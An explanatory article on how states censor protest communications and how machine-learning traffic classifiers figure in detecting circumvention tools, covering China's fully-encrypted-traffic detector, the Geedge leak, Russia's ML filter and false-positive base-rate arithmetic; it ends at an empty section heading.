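# How machine learning changes the contest between censors and protest communication tools

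## How protest messages travel and how states block them

Internet censorship is a state's control over what people can read, publish or send online. During protests it ranges from deleting single posts to an internet shutdown, in which the state deliberately cuts or severely slows service in an area or the whole country. Protesters respond with circumvention tools, such as a virtual private network (VPN) or Tor, which reach blocked services by relaying traffic through a server the censor has not blocked. In 2011 protesters in Tunisia and Egypt broadcast their uprisings over social media. Network cuts were rare then but have since become routine, as York (2026) recounts in *Digital Hopes, Real Power* for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

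Machine learning, meaning software that derives its rules from examples, can help a censor read posts and recognise what kind of traffic a connection carries. Which of these a censor can do depends on where along a message's route the censor is working.

### One post, from the street to its reader

When a student at a march films police firing tear gas and posts the clip with a warning about which street to avoid, the phone splits the post into packets, small blocks of data that each carry a destination address. It sends them by radio to the mobile operator's nearest mast. The operator passes them to the platform's servers abroad through a national gateway, one of the points where the country's networks join the rest of the world. The platform delivers the post to readers, many of them in the same city as the student and behind the same gateway, so a block at the gateway can stop the post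 on its way out or on its way back.

A government can act before the student sends anything. Phones get their apps from stores run by Apple and Google, and a state can order such an intermediary (a company between users and a tool) to withdraw an app, as India did with offline messaging apps in July 2026. Iran blocked both companies' stores in a wave of blocking that began in 2022, according to *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026), an audit of shutdown records by the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, and Conexion Segura y Libre, a Venezuelan digital rights group. Withdrawing an app mostly hurts people who have not yet installed it, so the timing matters.

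A state can do the bluntest damage through the network operator. It can order the operator to cut mobile data around one square or across the country, or to throttle the connection, which leaves it up but too slow to use. Vodafone states in its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) that its licences oblige it to obey lawful shutdown orders, which may cut data and leave voice calls working, and that some governments can restrict access without involving the provider. In Togo, after protests broke out in June 2025, the authorities blocked Facebook, Signal, Telegram, YouTube and the search engine DuckDuckGo. They also throttled the whole internet from 9 am to midnight every day from 1 July to 5 September, according to Rosson and Anthonio (2026) in *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, the annual shutdown count of the digital rights group Access Now.

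Operators can also block single services. They can drop packets bound for listed numerical addresses, or tamper with the domain name system, the directory that turns a site's name into such an address. After the 2021 coup, operators in Myanmar mostly blocked addresses, with some tampering with the domain name system. Address blocking is crude because many unrelated sites may share one address at a hosting company. The legitimate traffic a censor disrupts this way is called collateral damage, and much of the contest in later years depends on how much of it a government will tolerate.

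Censors install deep packet inspection (DPI) equipment at the gateway and, increasingly, inside operators' networks. An ordinary router needs only a packet's destination address, but DPI equipment examines the contents, sizes and timing of packets and can slow or block a connection based on what it finds. DPI is easiest to run where all traffic passes through a few points, and some governments are rearranging their networks to create such points. In July 2025, Kyrgyzstan's president ordered every provider to route international traffic through one state-run company, ElKat, according to *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the main essay in that year's edition of Freedom on the Net, an annual assessment by the nonprofit Freedom House. Filtering equipment can also degrade service without blocking anything in particular. Pakistan's government blamed a slow internet on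 submarine cables and VPN use, but researchers traced it to new censorship technology from a China-based firm (Freedom House, 2025).

DPI can read less than it once could because nearly all apps now use TLS, the encryption that secures ordinary websites. TLS hides the student's words and the clip from everyone between the phone and the platform, but the destination address, packet sizes and timing stay visible, and often the site's name does too. One server may host thousands of sites and needs the name to present the right security certificate, so the phone sends the name in its opening message, before encryption begins. A censor who finds a banned name in this field, called the server name indication, can cut the connection immediately. An extension called Encrypted Client Hello hides the name, but a censor can block every connection that uses it.

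TLS encryption ends at the platform's servers, so the company can read the post, and a state with power over the company can have it removed. In February 2026 India cut the deadline for platforms to take down content flagged by the authorities from 36 hours to three. Vesteinsson notes that this leaves little time for checking and pushes companies to remove content first. With end-to-end encrypted messengers such as Signal and WhatsApp, only the phones at either end hold the keys, so the company can't read the messages. A government that wants to stop a particular message has to block the whole service or get hold of a phone.

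Blocking whole services is getting more common and can backfire. On 4 September 2025 Nepal banned 26 platforms that had failed to register with the government. The ban set off mass protests, during which security forces reportedly killed more than 75 people. The government lifted the ban after four days, and the prime minister resigned soon afterwards.

A complete internet shutdown blocks almost everything, but it also does the most damage. *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes how flights stopped, banking failed, and communities recovering from an earthquake lost emergency communications when the Taliban switched off Afghanistan's internet for two days in September 2025. An allowlist reduces the damage by keeping chosen services or users connected while blocking everything else by default. Since September 2025, Russia has kept a register of services that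 providers should leave running during shutdowns, including state media, the social network VK and the state-owned messenger Max. The register has not always worked, since people reported that even listed sites were down during the cuts around Victory Day in May 2026. Iran has also applied allowlists to users, leaving a privileged minority connected.

### Relays, volunteers and phones in a crowd

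A VPN encrypts everything leaving the phone and sends it to a proxy, a server outside the censor's reach, which forwards it to the real destination. A censor at the gateway sees one encrypted connection to an unfamiliar address, with no sign of Facebook or Signal, so it has to spot proxies instead of forbidden sites. The easiest method is to look up the addresses of known VPN companies. Censors can also recognise the opening exchange of a common VPN protocol, or have domestic services detect VPN users. RKS Global, a research group, found in 2026 that many mainstream Russian services were checking their own users for signs of a VPN. Over five years, governments in at least 21 of 72 countries blocked anti-censorship tools, according to Freedom House's *Tunnel Vision*.

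Tor is a free network that passes traffic through a chain of volunteer-run relays, normally three, so that no single relay has both the user's address and the destination. Its main relays are publicly listed and therefore easy to block, so users in censored countries enter through unlisted relays called bridges. Snowflake, one of Tor's entry methods, turns volunteers' web browsers into short-lived proxies. A matching service pairs a user with a volunteer, and their browsers connect through WebRTC, the technology behind video calls on web pages. The volunteers' addresses change so often that any blocklist is soon out of date. A censor could block WebRTC outright, but that would also break ordinary video calls, which is largely what protects Snowflake. Snowflake can be slow because a volunteer's home connection may be poor, and the connection may drop during an upload.

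None of this helps if no internet traffic can leave the country. During such a shutdown, protesters can use a mesh network, in which nearby phones pass messages directly to one another, typically over Bluetooth. Each phone relays messages for its neighbours, so a message can cross a crowd without a mast or gateway. Each hop has a short range, so the chain breaks where the crowd thins out, and both sender and reader need to have installed the app beforehand. The other option is satellite internet, which, unlike a mesh network, reaches the outside world, but it needs a terminal that police can find and confiscate.

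### Fixed rules, trained classifiers and language models

Most blocking still depends on exact matches. *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques* (Hall, Aaron and colleagues, 2023), written for the Internet Research Task Force, names four usual kinds of blocklist entry: keywords, domain names, protocols and IP addresses. A censor lists a banned word or a telltale sequence of bytes (a signature), and equipment checks each post or packet for it. Matching is fast, and anyone can see afterwards why an item was blocked, but it is easy to evade. A deliberate misspelling gets past a keyword list. Fully encrypted circumvention protocols encrypt every byte so that their traffic looks random from the first packet, which leaves no fixed sequence to list.

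A traffic classifier predicts a connection's type from its visible features. Some classifiers use hand-written rules, while others learn their rules from examples. To train one, engineers collect many connections known to be VPN traffic and many more known to be ordinary. They reduce each connection to a row of numbers that records the sizes of the first packets, the gaps between them, and the ratio of data sent to data received. A training program then adjusts the weight on each number until the combined score separates the two groups as well as it can. A first packet of 600 bytes and a reply after 40 milliseconds are each unremarkable, but some combination of such ordinary values may appear much more often in VPN traffic than elsewhere. A trained model can therefore flag a connection that matches no entry on a list of known signatures.

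Machine learning also blocks innocent connections by mistake, which exact matching mostly avoids. The model gives each connection a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the equipment blocks it. A lower threshold catches more proxies but also breaks more innocent connections. Because ordinary connections vastly outnumber circumvention traffic, even a small rate of false alarms can produce far more wrong blocks than correct ones.

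A traffic classifier used to detect proxies may be tiny, with a few hundred decision rules or a modest neural network, because it has to classify enormous numbers of connections almost instantly. It processes numerical data about packets, not the text of messages. A large language model is far bigger, with billions of adjustable values, and is trained on huge amounts of text. It can recognize a euphemism for a banned anniversary, which a keyword list would miss, or distinguish a joke about a protest from a call to join one, which a keyword list would confuse. But it needs readable text, and TLS has already encrypted the text by the time it reaches the gateway. A language model is therefore more useful on the platform itself, or in a police office with a seized phone. Better language models do not automatically improve proxy detection, and claims about "AI censorship" that don't distinguish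 language models from traffic classifiers are hard to evaluate.

For a long time, it was unclear how much censors used either kind of model. The IRTF draft reports only "indications" that censors use probabilistic machine learning.

### What the message is for

The student's post served three purposes. The line about the street was for coordinating on the spot. Such messages are a few words long, meant for people within a kilometre or so, and useless an hour later. Everyone in the crowd needs a working channel for them, including people who have never configured anything, and a local cut to mobile data does the most harm here. Mesh apps suit these messages well, but a VPN doesn't help once the mobile masts are off.

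To reach the wider public, protest messages must reach people who have made no special effort to receive them. Even if every marcher in Togo had had a perfect VPN, their posts would have missed neighbours without one, and those neighbours are the people a movement hopes to win over. A state can often keep messages from the wider public by quietly removing posts or by blocking a platform, even if technically skilled users can easily get around the block. Mesh networks are little use for reaching people beyond the edge of the crowd.

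Evidence for journalists, courts and relatives abroad has nearly the opposite requirements. Video files are large, but they can wait, and a single working link may be enough to send them. Tanzania imposed a five-day nationwide blackout during a lethal crackdown that began on 29 October 2025. Citizens filmed the killings anyway, and the activist Maria Surungi told Access Now that her side got the material out "in small batches" during the blackout. It became part of the documentation once service returned. For this purpose, the shutdown only caused a delay, but it probably disrupted the other two purposes far more. UN News (2026) reported that Iran's near-total blackout in January 2026 severely limited what citizens, journalists and civil society groups could share.

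Governments may have begun targeting satellite users because a single link is so useful. Access Now recorded 14 satellite internet shutdowns in seven countries in 2025, up from four in 2024. Governments mostly used confiscation, arrests and sudden permit fees rather than technical methods.

### Counting shutdowns

Access Now and its partners documented at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Rosson and Anthonio link 64 of them, about a fifth, in 19 countries, to protests and political instability. Armed conflict triggered nearly twice as many, 125. Authorities publicly acknowledged only a third of the protest-related shutdowns. The total includes a record 94 platform blocks in 40 countries.

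These figures depend heavily on what counts as one shutdown. Access Now's *KeepItOn data methodology* sets a minimum of one hour and is designed to count decisions by an authority. A series of cuts under one order is therefore one shutdown, and the six exam-season shutdowns counted in Iraq in 2025 cover 52 separate disruptions. If a government instead decides on a new cut each day of a protest, each one counts. A platform block that lasts for years counts once each year. Blocked news sites do not count, because Access Now restricts the term "shutdown" to disruptions of services that people use to talk to one another.

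The Internet Society's audit with Conexion Segura y Libre lists 59 exam-related shutdowns for 2025, compared with Access Now's 11, probably because the audit counts individual disruptions. Protest-related shutdowns in the audit fell from 49 in 2019 to 23 in 2024. This is weak evidence that governments have lost interest in such shutdowns, because the same dataset files 389 cases under "government action", a category for orders with no clearly established motive, and some of those were surely about protests. The audit is more informative about duration, with 70.8% of all incidents lasting a day or less and service blocks still in force having a median age of more than 900 days.

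Freedom on the Net 2026, which Freedom House released in October, scores internet freedom in 38 countries but does not produce a worldwide total. These countries are home to about 71% of internet users. The report covers June 2025 to May 2026 and found a decline for the sixteenth year running, with conditions worsening in 16 countries and improving in eight. Vesteinsson records two national shutdowns in Iran in that period, one of 20 days in January and one of about 88 days from February, the longest in the series. The Internet Society's audit treats the same months as one continuous shutdown that began on 8 January and was still in force when the audit was published in August.

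A low shutdown count can also mean that control is already complete. Access Now lists two shutdowns for China in 2025, against 95 for Myanmar and 65 for India, and explains that China's permanent filtering reduces its need for shutdowns. India's number is high partly because its authorities must publish their orders. The Internet Society says highly targeted throttling through DPI is among the hardest restrictions to confirm from outside, so the totals are least reliable for the kind of interference in which a trained classifier would be most useful.

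## China's detector for fully encrypted traffic

In November 2021 a new part of the Great Firewall (China's national filtering systems) began to block three fully encrypted protocols: Shadowsocks, VMess and obfs4, which disguises connections to Tor bridges. On 6 November people in China began reporting that their Shadowsocks and VMess servers had stopped working. Two days later, as the Communist Party's Central Committee opened a four-day meeting, a developer of Outline, an app built on Shadowsocks, noticed a sudden drop in use from China.

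Since May 2019, Chinese censors had been using a two-step method to find Shadowsocks servers. Their equipment flagged suspicious connections by the length and randomness of the first packet, then contacted the suspected server to check whether it responded like a proxy, a technique called active probing. Developers changed their servers so that probes revealed nothing useful, which kept the tools working from September 2020. The new system could block a connection by passively analyzing its traffic, without probing the server.

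Wu, Sippe and colleagues, in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* (2023), inferred the firewall's rules by sending packets of invented bytes from rented servers in Beijing to rented servers in San Francisco. After a block, the firewall drops everything from the same client to the same server and port for up to three minutes, which made blocks easy to confirm. The researchers followed each test packet with five attempts to reconnect, one second apart, and counted it as blocked if all five failed. Because the firewall only acted some of the time, they sent each packet up to 25 times before concluding that it didn't trigger blocking.

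An early test showed that blocking depends partly on how many of a packet's bits are set to 1. For each of the 256 possible bytes, the team sent packets that repeated that byte 100 times. Forty of the bytes triggered a block, and each of those has exactly four of its eight bits set to 1. Seventy bytes have that property, and the 30 that got through were all printable characters (the letters, digits and punctuation of plain English text). The team then alternated two bytes that had not triggered a block on their own, one with seven set bits and one with a single set bit. The mixture was blocked because it averaged four set bits per byte.

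The firewall was counting set bits, a test for randomness that takes little computation. Encryption produces ones and zeros in nearly equal numbers, so a fully encrypted packet averages close to four set bits per byte. Ordinary protocols usually average fewer because their headers contain text and long runs of zeros. The opening TLS message from a 2022 version of Chrome averaged 1.56.

### Five ways to pass

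The firewall has a short list of features found in ordinary traffic and treats everything else as suspect. It has no description of Shadowsocks itself. A connection passes if its first data packet meets any one of five tests. For example, a packet might consist of the six bytes 49 fa e3 91 5c 83, in hexadecimal. Real packets are longer, but the arithmetic is the same. In binary, these bytes contain 3, 6, 5, 3, 4 and 3 set bits, or 24 in all.

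| The connection passes if the first packet... | The example packet | Result |
|---|---|---|
| averages at most 3.4 set bits per byte, or at least 4.6 | 24 bits over 6 bytes, an average of 4.0 | Fails |
| begins with six printable characters | the second byte, fa, is not printable | Fails |
| is more than half printable characters | 2 of 6 bytes are printable | Fails |
| has more than 20 printable characters in a row | the longest run is 1 | Fails |
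| begins like TLS or HTTP, the protocol of unencrypted web pages | 49 fa e3 matches neither | Fails |

The packet fails every test, so the connection can be blocked. If its first three bytes were replaced with 16 03 03, the start of a TLS connection, it would pass regardless of the bytes that followed. The TLS test even accepts version numbers that nobody has defined yet. Starting the packet with an HTTP command such as GET, followed by a space, would also be enough. No test exempts Chinese text, and strings of Chinese characters triggered blocks in both encodings the researchers tried.

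Random data rarely passes by chance. About one in 40,000 packets of 100 random bytes falls outside the band from 3.4 to 4.6, and about one in 380 begins with six printable characters. The firewall would therefore block almost every Shadowsocks connection if it examined them all.

The detector reads only the first data packet sent from a client in China to a server abroad. When the researchers sent a single exclamation mark and then, a second later, 200 random bytes, the connection stayed open all 25 times. The detector also ignores UDP, a transport protocol common in video calls, so some Shadowsocks users found that FaceTime worked while most websites didn't.

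Wu and colleagues inferred their rules from outside the firewall, so the rules could be incomplete. To check them, they collected 442,928 distinct packet openings that the rules would block from real traffic at an American university, padded them with random data and sent them through the firewall. It blocked all but one. From that exception, they identified a second TLS pattern, which they added to the list. The sample covered only one campus's traffic, but this is a strong result for a system that nobody outside the censorship apparatus had seen.

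### How the censor limited the damage

The researchers also used the university traffic to estimate how many ordinary connections such a rule would break. Between July and September 2022, they applied their rules, without blocking anything, to 1.7 billion connections at the University of Colorado Boulder. The rules would have blocked about 0.6% of them, or 9.7 million. Few people on an American campus need a circumvention tool, and many of the flagged connections began with the same few bytes, which would not happen with random data. The 0.6% is therefore close to a false positive rate, the share of ordinary connections that a classifier wrongly flags. If a censor applied the rule everywhere at that rate, most of the connections it blocked would be innocent.

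China applied the detector to only some addresses. In May 2022 the researchers scanned a sample of the internet from Beijing and got clear results for 5.5 million addresses, of which 98% were unaffected. The affected ones belonged to companies that rent out virtual servers, where people tend to set up proxies. The detector covered much of Alibaba's US network, much of the hosting company Constant's network, and some address ranges at Amazon, DigitalOcean and Linode. It didn't affect Akamai or Cloudflare, which deliver large websites and don't typically rent servers to individuals.

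Even within the chosen ranges, the firewall blocked only 26.3% of the connections that failed its tests, apparently at random. An app that opens ten connections through a proxy still has less than a 5% chance of getting all ten through, and the first block makes the server unreachable for up to three minutes. A harmless program that connects once gets through about three times in four. Random blocking therefore disrupts sustained use the most, and proxies are used that way. Wu and colleagues suggest that it may also save computing power. Another sign of limited resources is that when they triggered blocks on 500 ports of one server at once, about 40% of the blocks lasted only ten seconds.

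### How the tools adapted

Developers can easily evade a rule this simple once they know it. A Shadowsocks connection begins with 16 or 32 random bytes that help set up the encryption. On 13 January 2022 the researchers told developers that they could make the first six of those bytes printable, or make the first three look like TLS, without weakening the encryption or changing the server. By the next day three developers had added the option to their apps.

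Wu and colleagues called this a stopgap, since a censor could beat it by skipping the first few bytes and testing the rest. Their second method is harder to counter, and a modified version of Shadowsocks adopted it in October 2022. The app adds ones or zeros until the packet's average falls outside the suspect range, then shuffles all the bits into an order that both ends derive from a shared secret, such as the password. The receiver reverses the shuffle and discards the padding. The padding adds at most 17.6% to the data sent.

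Both methods reportedly still worked in China in February 2023, more than a year after the first was released. One circumvention provider reported that its service in Iran went from completely blocked to 850,000 daily users after it switched on Outline's version of the fix. Nobody outside knows why the Chinese censors let such a simple workaround succeed for so long. Perhaps too few people used it to matter, or perhaps a stricter test would have disrupted too much other traffic.

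A hand-written rule was enough to cripple the most popular family of tools overnight, but it could not catch a proxy that uses real TLS, because such a proxy passes on its first three bytes. To catch it, the censor has to study the sizes, directions and timing of later packets, and machine learning can help with this. When a user opens a secure website through a TLS proxy, one TLS handshake (the opening exchange that sets up the encryption) takes place inside another. The outer layer hides the contents of the inner handshake but not its back-and-forth of packets. In tests reported in *CenShaper* (Hussain, Ortwein and Ensafi, 2026), a classifier that looks for this pattern caught more than 85% of undisguised proxy connections at a false positive rate of 1%.

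### Inside the Geedge leak

Until recently, outsiders could only guess whether China's censors had built anything similar. On 11 September 2025, about 600 gigabytes of source code, work logs and internal messages appeared online. They came from Geedge Networks, a company founded in 2018, and the MESA laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Mingshi Wu, in *Geedge & MESA Leak* (2025), traces both to Fang Binxing, known as the father of the Great Firewall. Fang is Geedge's chief scientist, and many of its engineers came from MESA. Geedge's main product is the Tiangou Secure Gateway (TSG), a DPI system that telecom operators install in their networks.

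The developers of Lantern, a circumvention tool, keep a catalogue of technical findings from the leak. Language-model agents extracted the entries from the raw files, and each entry has a confidence label. A single entry is rarely conclusive, but together the entries give a fair idea of what the engineers were working on.

The clearest case of a trained model running on live traffic involves encrypted voice calls, not proxies. Engineers investigating packet loss at a test site in Xinjiang, which handled 25 to 70 gigabits a second, traced it to a plugin called tsg_vulpes. The plugin ran a trained model to recognise these calls in real time, and the losses stopped when the engineers switched it off. *Traffic-shape / statistical fingerprinting*, a page of the catalogue, rates this finding as high confidence. The model was evidently accurate enough to try but too slow to keep using, at least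 on that hardware. The same page also lists, with medium confidence, meeting notes from late 2021 that schedule a live release of a detector for encrypted video.

Nearly all the machine learning aimed at circumvention tools is in research projects and student theses. In 2023 one researcher trained classifiers on captured traffic from Psiphon, Surfshark, TorGuard and Hotspot Shield, all VPNs or similar tools. Another project tried to tell which website a Tor user was visiting through obfs4 or Snowflake, and made the task easier by assuming that the user only visits sites on a fixed list. A master's thesis combined port scans with patterns in passing traffic and reported 92.44% accuracy at identifying VPN servers in an online test. None of these studies shows that a national firewall used its methods.

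One student assignment is more troubling because it may have used internet traffic from the population of a Geedge customer to help train the next detector. The assignment used a graph neural network, a model that learns from the pattern of who connects to whom, to find VPN, proxy and Tor servers. Its training data was a day of connection records from a database whose name includes P19, the code Geedge used for its project in Pakistan.

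The laboratory's researchers also read the academic literature closely. One set of notes analyzes a 2024 paper on spotting a TLS handshake inside a proxy connection. The notes' author estimated that the Great Firewall could tolerate a false positive rate below 0.6%. Wu and colleagues had published the same figure a year earlier, and the estimate quite possibly came from them. The notes also record that detection falls from 60–80% to 10–30% when a proxy carries several connections at once through a single tunnel.

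The detection rules written for named tools look much simpler. To recognise IvacyVPN, the system checks for six specific bytes in a UDP packet and a first packet of exactly 42 bytes, according to *Fully-encrypted protocol detection*, another page of the catalogue. A separate component compares the sequence of a connection's packet sizes with stored patterns. A database query flags anyone who contacts 30 or more servers on high-numbered ports within five seconds and exchanges a few packets with each in a protocol the system can't identify. An engineer chose all those numbers by hand. Hussain and colleagues also cite the leaked code as evidence that Geedge fingerprints circumvention tools by packet size and direction.

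The leak also contains a more thorough set of statistical tests for randomness than the bit-counting rule. A researcher at MESA packaged a standard suite of more than a dozen such tests, published by the US standards institute NIST, and tried it on WeChat calls and Telegram messages. Like the bit-counting rule, these tests need no training. An internal overview describes a two-stage process for detecting VPNs, which checks for known signatures first and then applies statistical and behavioural features to the remaining traffic. Trained models could be used in the second stage, but the overview doesn't establish that they were.

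Fixed fingerprints have the usual strengths of exact matching, but they need constant updating. A developer can break the IvacyVPN rule by adding a single byte of padding, and someone at Geedge then has to capture the new version and write a new rule. A classifier that recognised tunnels in general would avoid much of this work, which is probably why the laboratory kept trying to build one.

### The firewall in 2025 and 2026

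For *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* (2026), Ablove, Walker and colleagues rebuilt TSG from the leaked code and ran it on their own machines. They found quirks in how it generates random numbers and reads packets, and matched them to equipment operating in China. The match with the Great Firewall is only partial. *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that only one of the firewall's three known systems for forging domain name system replies behaves like Geedge's code. Other suppliers presumably built the other two. A match in forged replies can't establish who built the detector of November 2021.

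Ablove and colleagues were unimpressed by TSG's engineering. Its core parts are written in a programming language that makes memory errors easy, and the developers had copied code from several outside sources. In one case, an update to the database of app signatures caused the packet-processing engine to restart. The researchers expect circumvention developers to find exploitable bugs in TSG.

The leak also showed that earlier studies had missed much of what China and Geedge's other customers block. Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) extracted 6.9 million domain names from the files and tested them from five locations. They found that 298,955 of the censored domains, or 93.7%, appear on neither of the two lists most researchers use to measure censorship.

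Less is known about the bit-counting detector's current state. Wu and colleagues last confirmed its rules on 16 February 2023, and no later field test seems to be public. All their Chinese test machines were in Beijing, which is a more serious limitation now than it was then. Geedge has built provincial censorship systems independent of the national one, according to Human Rights in China's *Largest Ever GFW Data Leak Exposes China's Online Censorship System* (2025), so a tool that works in Beijing may fail in Xinjiang. Developers still plan for first-packet blocking, and some are now training models to give proxy traffic the shape of ordinary website traffic.

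### Selling the firewall abroad

Geedge sells much the same equipment to other governments. InterSecLab, a research group that spent months studying the leaked documents, found contracts with Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and a fifth country it could not identify. The group worked in a consortium with Amnesty International, the Tor Project, the campaign group Justice For Myanmar and several newspapers. *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (Global Voices, 2025) summarises what they learned about each client.

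Geedge started in Kazakhstan. *MADLink (Mandarin Translation) is Live* (2026), citing a later InterSecLab investigation, reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer ADLINK shipped Geedge 1,708 network appliances between 2019 and 2020 that ended up in the Kazakh system. Geedge began work in Ethiopia around 2021, after war had broken out in Tigray, and the researchers concluded that the system there served to detect and respond to social unrest. In Pakistan, Geedge took over in 2023 from Sandvine, a Canadian firm that left under pressure from US sanctions. Geedge built on the hardware Sandvine had left behind, and Pakistan ended up with better detection of circumvention tools than before.

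Myanmar became a client the same year, two years after its military coup. Geedge helped the junta block 55 apps, including Signal, WhatsApp, Tor and VPNs. The news site ForkLog reports that Geedge staff had identified and classified 281 VPN services in Myanmar, and that 81 million connections were monitored simultaneously. Frontiir, one of the internet providers with Geedge hardware in its data centres, had received investment from Denmark, Norway and the UK. It denies helping with censorship or surveillance.

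For protesters, being recognised may be worse than being blocked. InterSecLab's list of product functions, quoted by OSnews, includes analysing traffic in an area during a protest and identifying individuals who use circumvention tools. In Xinjiang, Geedge has tested alerts that go off when a chosen person opens such a tool or enters a designated area. It has also tested maps that show where a monitored group is, so that police can spot an unusual gathering. A false positive in a system like this can put a person under suspicion, whereas one in a blocking rule would only break a connection. Access also extends beyond the client government. Company employees in China manage the systems remotely, and InterSecLab found that Geedge shared data about clients' internet users with students at the MESA laboratory.

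These purchases have not replaced cruder methods. By Access Now's count, Pakistan still had 21 internet shutdowns in 2024, with Geedge's system in the country, and Myanmar's junta ordered 74.

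## Russia's machine-learning filter and the problem of false alarms

In November 2026 Forbes Russia reported that Roskomnadzor, Russia's media and internet regulator, had added machine learning to the country's traffic filters. The project cost 2.27 billion roubles (about $25 million) and appears in the official outline of the agency's digital programme for 2026 to 2028. The agency has disclosed only that the model is Russian-made and runs on its own infrastructure, according to Meduza's *Russia rolls out AI-powered Internet traffic filtering system* (2026). Antipov's news item for the Russian site SecurityLab, *Нейросеть решила, что вы используете VPN. И попробуйте теперь доказать обратное* (2026), says it is reportedly not a large language model.

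The model supplements the TSPU (Russian initials for "technical means of countering threats"), the DPI boxes that filter traffic inside Russian operators' networks. Roskomnadzor controls the boxes through a central system and can use them to block sites, slow connections or cut off whole protocols. The boxes already match traffic against lists of addresses, site names and signatures. A trained model could in principle recognise a VPN even after it had changed its address or the way it disguises its traffic.

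Roskomnadzor has published no test results, detection rate or count of false alarms for the new filter, so nobody outside the agency knows how well it works. Antipov points out that installing a model doesn't prove that blocking has improved. In May there were reports that the agency might use Astra AI, a platform from the Russian company Astra Group, but the programme outline names no product. Roskomnadzor also has a reason to overstate a modest upgrade, since federal agencies have to report on their adoption of AI, as CyberInsider noted in its coverage of the original plan.

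Most of the money is going into hardware. Roskomnadzor planned to spend almost 10.2 billion roubles on new and upgraded TSPU in 2026, more than four times the cost of the machine-learning project. The federal budget for the next three years sets aside a record 60 billion roubles for traffic filtering. The extra equipment lets the agency inspect more traffic whether or not the model works well.

### Live scoring or offline rule-writing

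Antipov describes two ways to build such a filter. The obvious one is to run a traffic classifier on live connections and slow or cut any that score too high. This could catch a new private server that isn't on any blocklist. But the equipment has to score an enormous number of connections, and any delay in scoring slows everyone's internet.

The alternative is to train the model offline and use it to write signatures. Engineers record traffic from many VPN apps, and the model searches the recordings for features that distinguish each app, such as a packet of a certain length followed by a certain reply. Roskomnadzor then sends the resulting rule to the TSPU boxes, which apply it like any other rule. The boxes need no extra computing power, and engineers can test a rule on recordings of ordinary traffic before releasing it. But a fixed rule is easy to break, like the hand-written rules in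 Geedge's code. A model may be able to write the replacement faster than an engineer, though.

Russian experts differ on which design Roskomnadzor has. Leonid Konik of Comnews Research, quoted in The Moscow Times' *Роскомнадзор потратил 2 миллиарда рублей на ИИ для блокировок VPN* (2026), thinks the agency currently uses the neural network to analyse signatures, which fits the offline design. He calls this a bare minimum and says Roskomnadzor will have to add behavioural analysis. In the same article, Dmitry Kuteinikov of RKS Global describes the model's main task as estimating the probability that someone is using a circumvention tool, which sounds more like live scoring.

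The budget makes live scoring of all traffic with a large model unlikely. In *On Precisely Detecting Censorship Circumvention in Real-World Networks* (2024), Wails, Sullivan and colleagues from Georgetown University and two other institutions found that one graphics processor running a neural network could classify about 3,500 connections a second. They estimated that a busy backbone link, which carries roughly 10 gigabits a second, would need at most 50 processors, costing $250,000. The TSPU could already handle about 380 terabits a second in early 2026, judging by the government's plan to expand their capacity 2.5-fold to 954 terabits by 2030. That equals the traffic of about 38,000 such links, and equipping them all at the same rate would cost more than $9 billion.

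The comparison is crude, because filters rarely run at full capacity and a smaller model on newer hardware would cost far less. Still, $25 million would not pay to run a large neural network on every connection in Russia. Roskomnadzor could afford a tiny model, a larger one run only on selected traffic, or the offline design. Geedge's engineers faced the same constraint with their live model in Xinjiang.

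### The 95% target

A month earlier, on 16 October, the Russian business daily Kommersant had reported that Russia's digital ministry had proposed a much more ambitious target of using AI to block VPNs with 95% effectiveness (*Пропускная дееспособность*, 2026). The newspaper had seen the measure in a draft of the national plan for adopting AI by 2030. To reach the target, the draft envisaged AI analysing the features of 70% of the VPN services that the authorities block.

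The ministry told Kommersant that the current version of the plan contains no such measure. A source familiar with the discussions said agencies had suggested many measures for the plan and some might never happen. The 95% figure is therefore a forecast from a draft the ministry no longer supports, and nobody has reported a test that produced it.

The same source said the authorities were already using "intelligent" algorithms to analyse traffic, but that these were not AI. This seems to conflict with the November report. Roskomnadzor may have finished the new model in the intervening weeks, or the source may have defined AI more narrowly than the officials who wrote the programme outline.

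It is also unclear what the 95% would have been a percentage of. A censor could block 95 of the 100 best-known VPN brands and leave thousands of private servers running. Even if the figure meant 95% of all VPN connections, a filter could exceed it by blocking every connection in Russia, so the figure would have to be read alongside the share of other connections blocked by mistake.

### Why rare targets produce false alarms

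A censor who blocks whatever the filter flags needs to know its precision, the share of flagged connections that really are circumvention traffic. Precision depends on the false positive rate, the detection rate (the share of circumvention connections that the filter flags) and the base rate (the share of all connections that are circumvention traffic).

precision = (detection rate × base rate) / (detection rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

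The top of the fraction counts the correct flags, and the bottom counts all flags, correct and mistaken.

Wails and colleagues applied this test to a leading method for spotting obfs4, the fully encrypted protocol that many Tor users rely on. The method uses a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions learned from examples, to sort connections by how random their packets look and how large they are. It detected 98% of obfs4 connections and wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary ones. When half the connections were obfs4, its precision was 97%. With one obfs4 connection for every thousand ordinary ones, its precision fell to 3%.

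The classifier performed equally well in both cases. It flags 98% of obfs4 connections and 3% of ordinary ones, so an obfs4 connection is about 32.7 times as likely to be flagged. In an even mix, there are 32.7 correct flags for each mistaken one, so 97% of flags are correct. If ordinary connections are a thousand times as common, the same 32.7 correct flags come with 1,000 mistaken ones, and 3% of flags are correct. In a million connections at a base rate of 0.1%, the filter would catch 980 of the 1,000 obfs4 connections and also block about 30,000 ordinary ones.

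The formula gives the precision of the decision tree, and of a better classifier that the team also tested, at other base rates.

| Base rate | Decision tree (98% detected, 3% false positives) | Neural network (almost all detected, 0.29% false positives) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 78% | 97% |
| 1% | 25% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 3% |

No public figure exists for the share of Russian connections that go through a circumvention tool, but it must be far higher than on an American campus, because so many popular services are blocked in Russia. Heavier VPN use helps the censor because a larger share of its flags are then correct. The decision tree still breaks 3% of ordinary connections at every base rate in the table.

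### What the campus data showed

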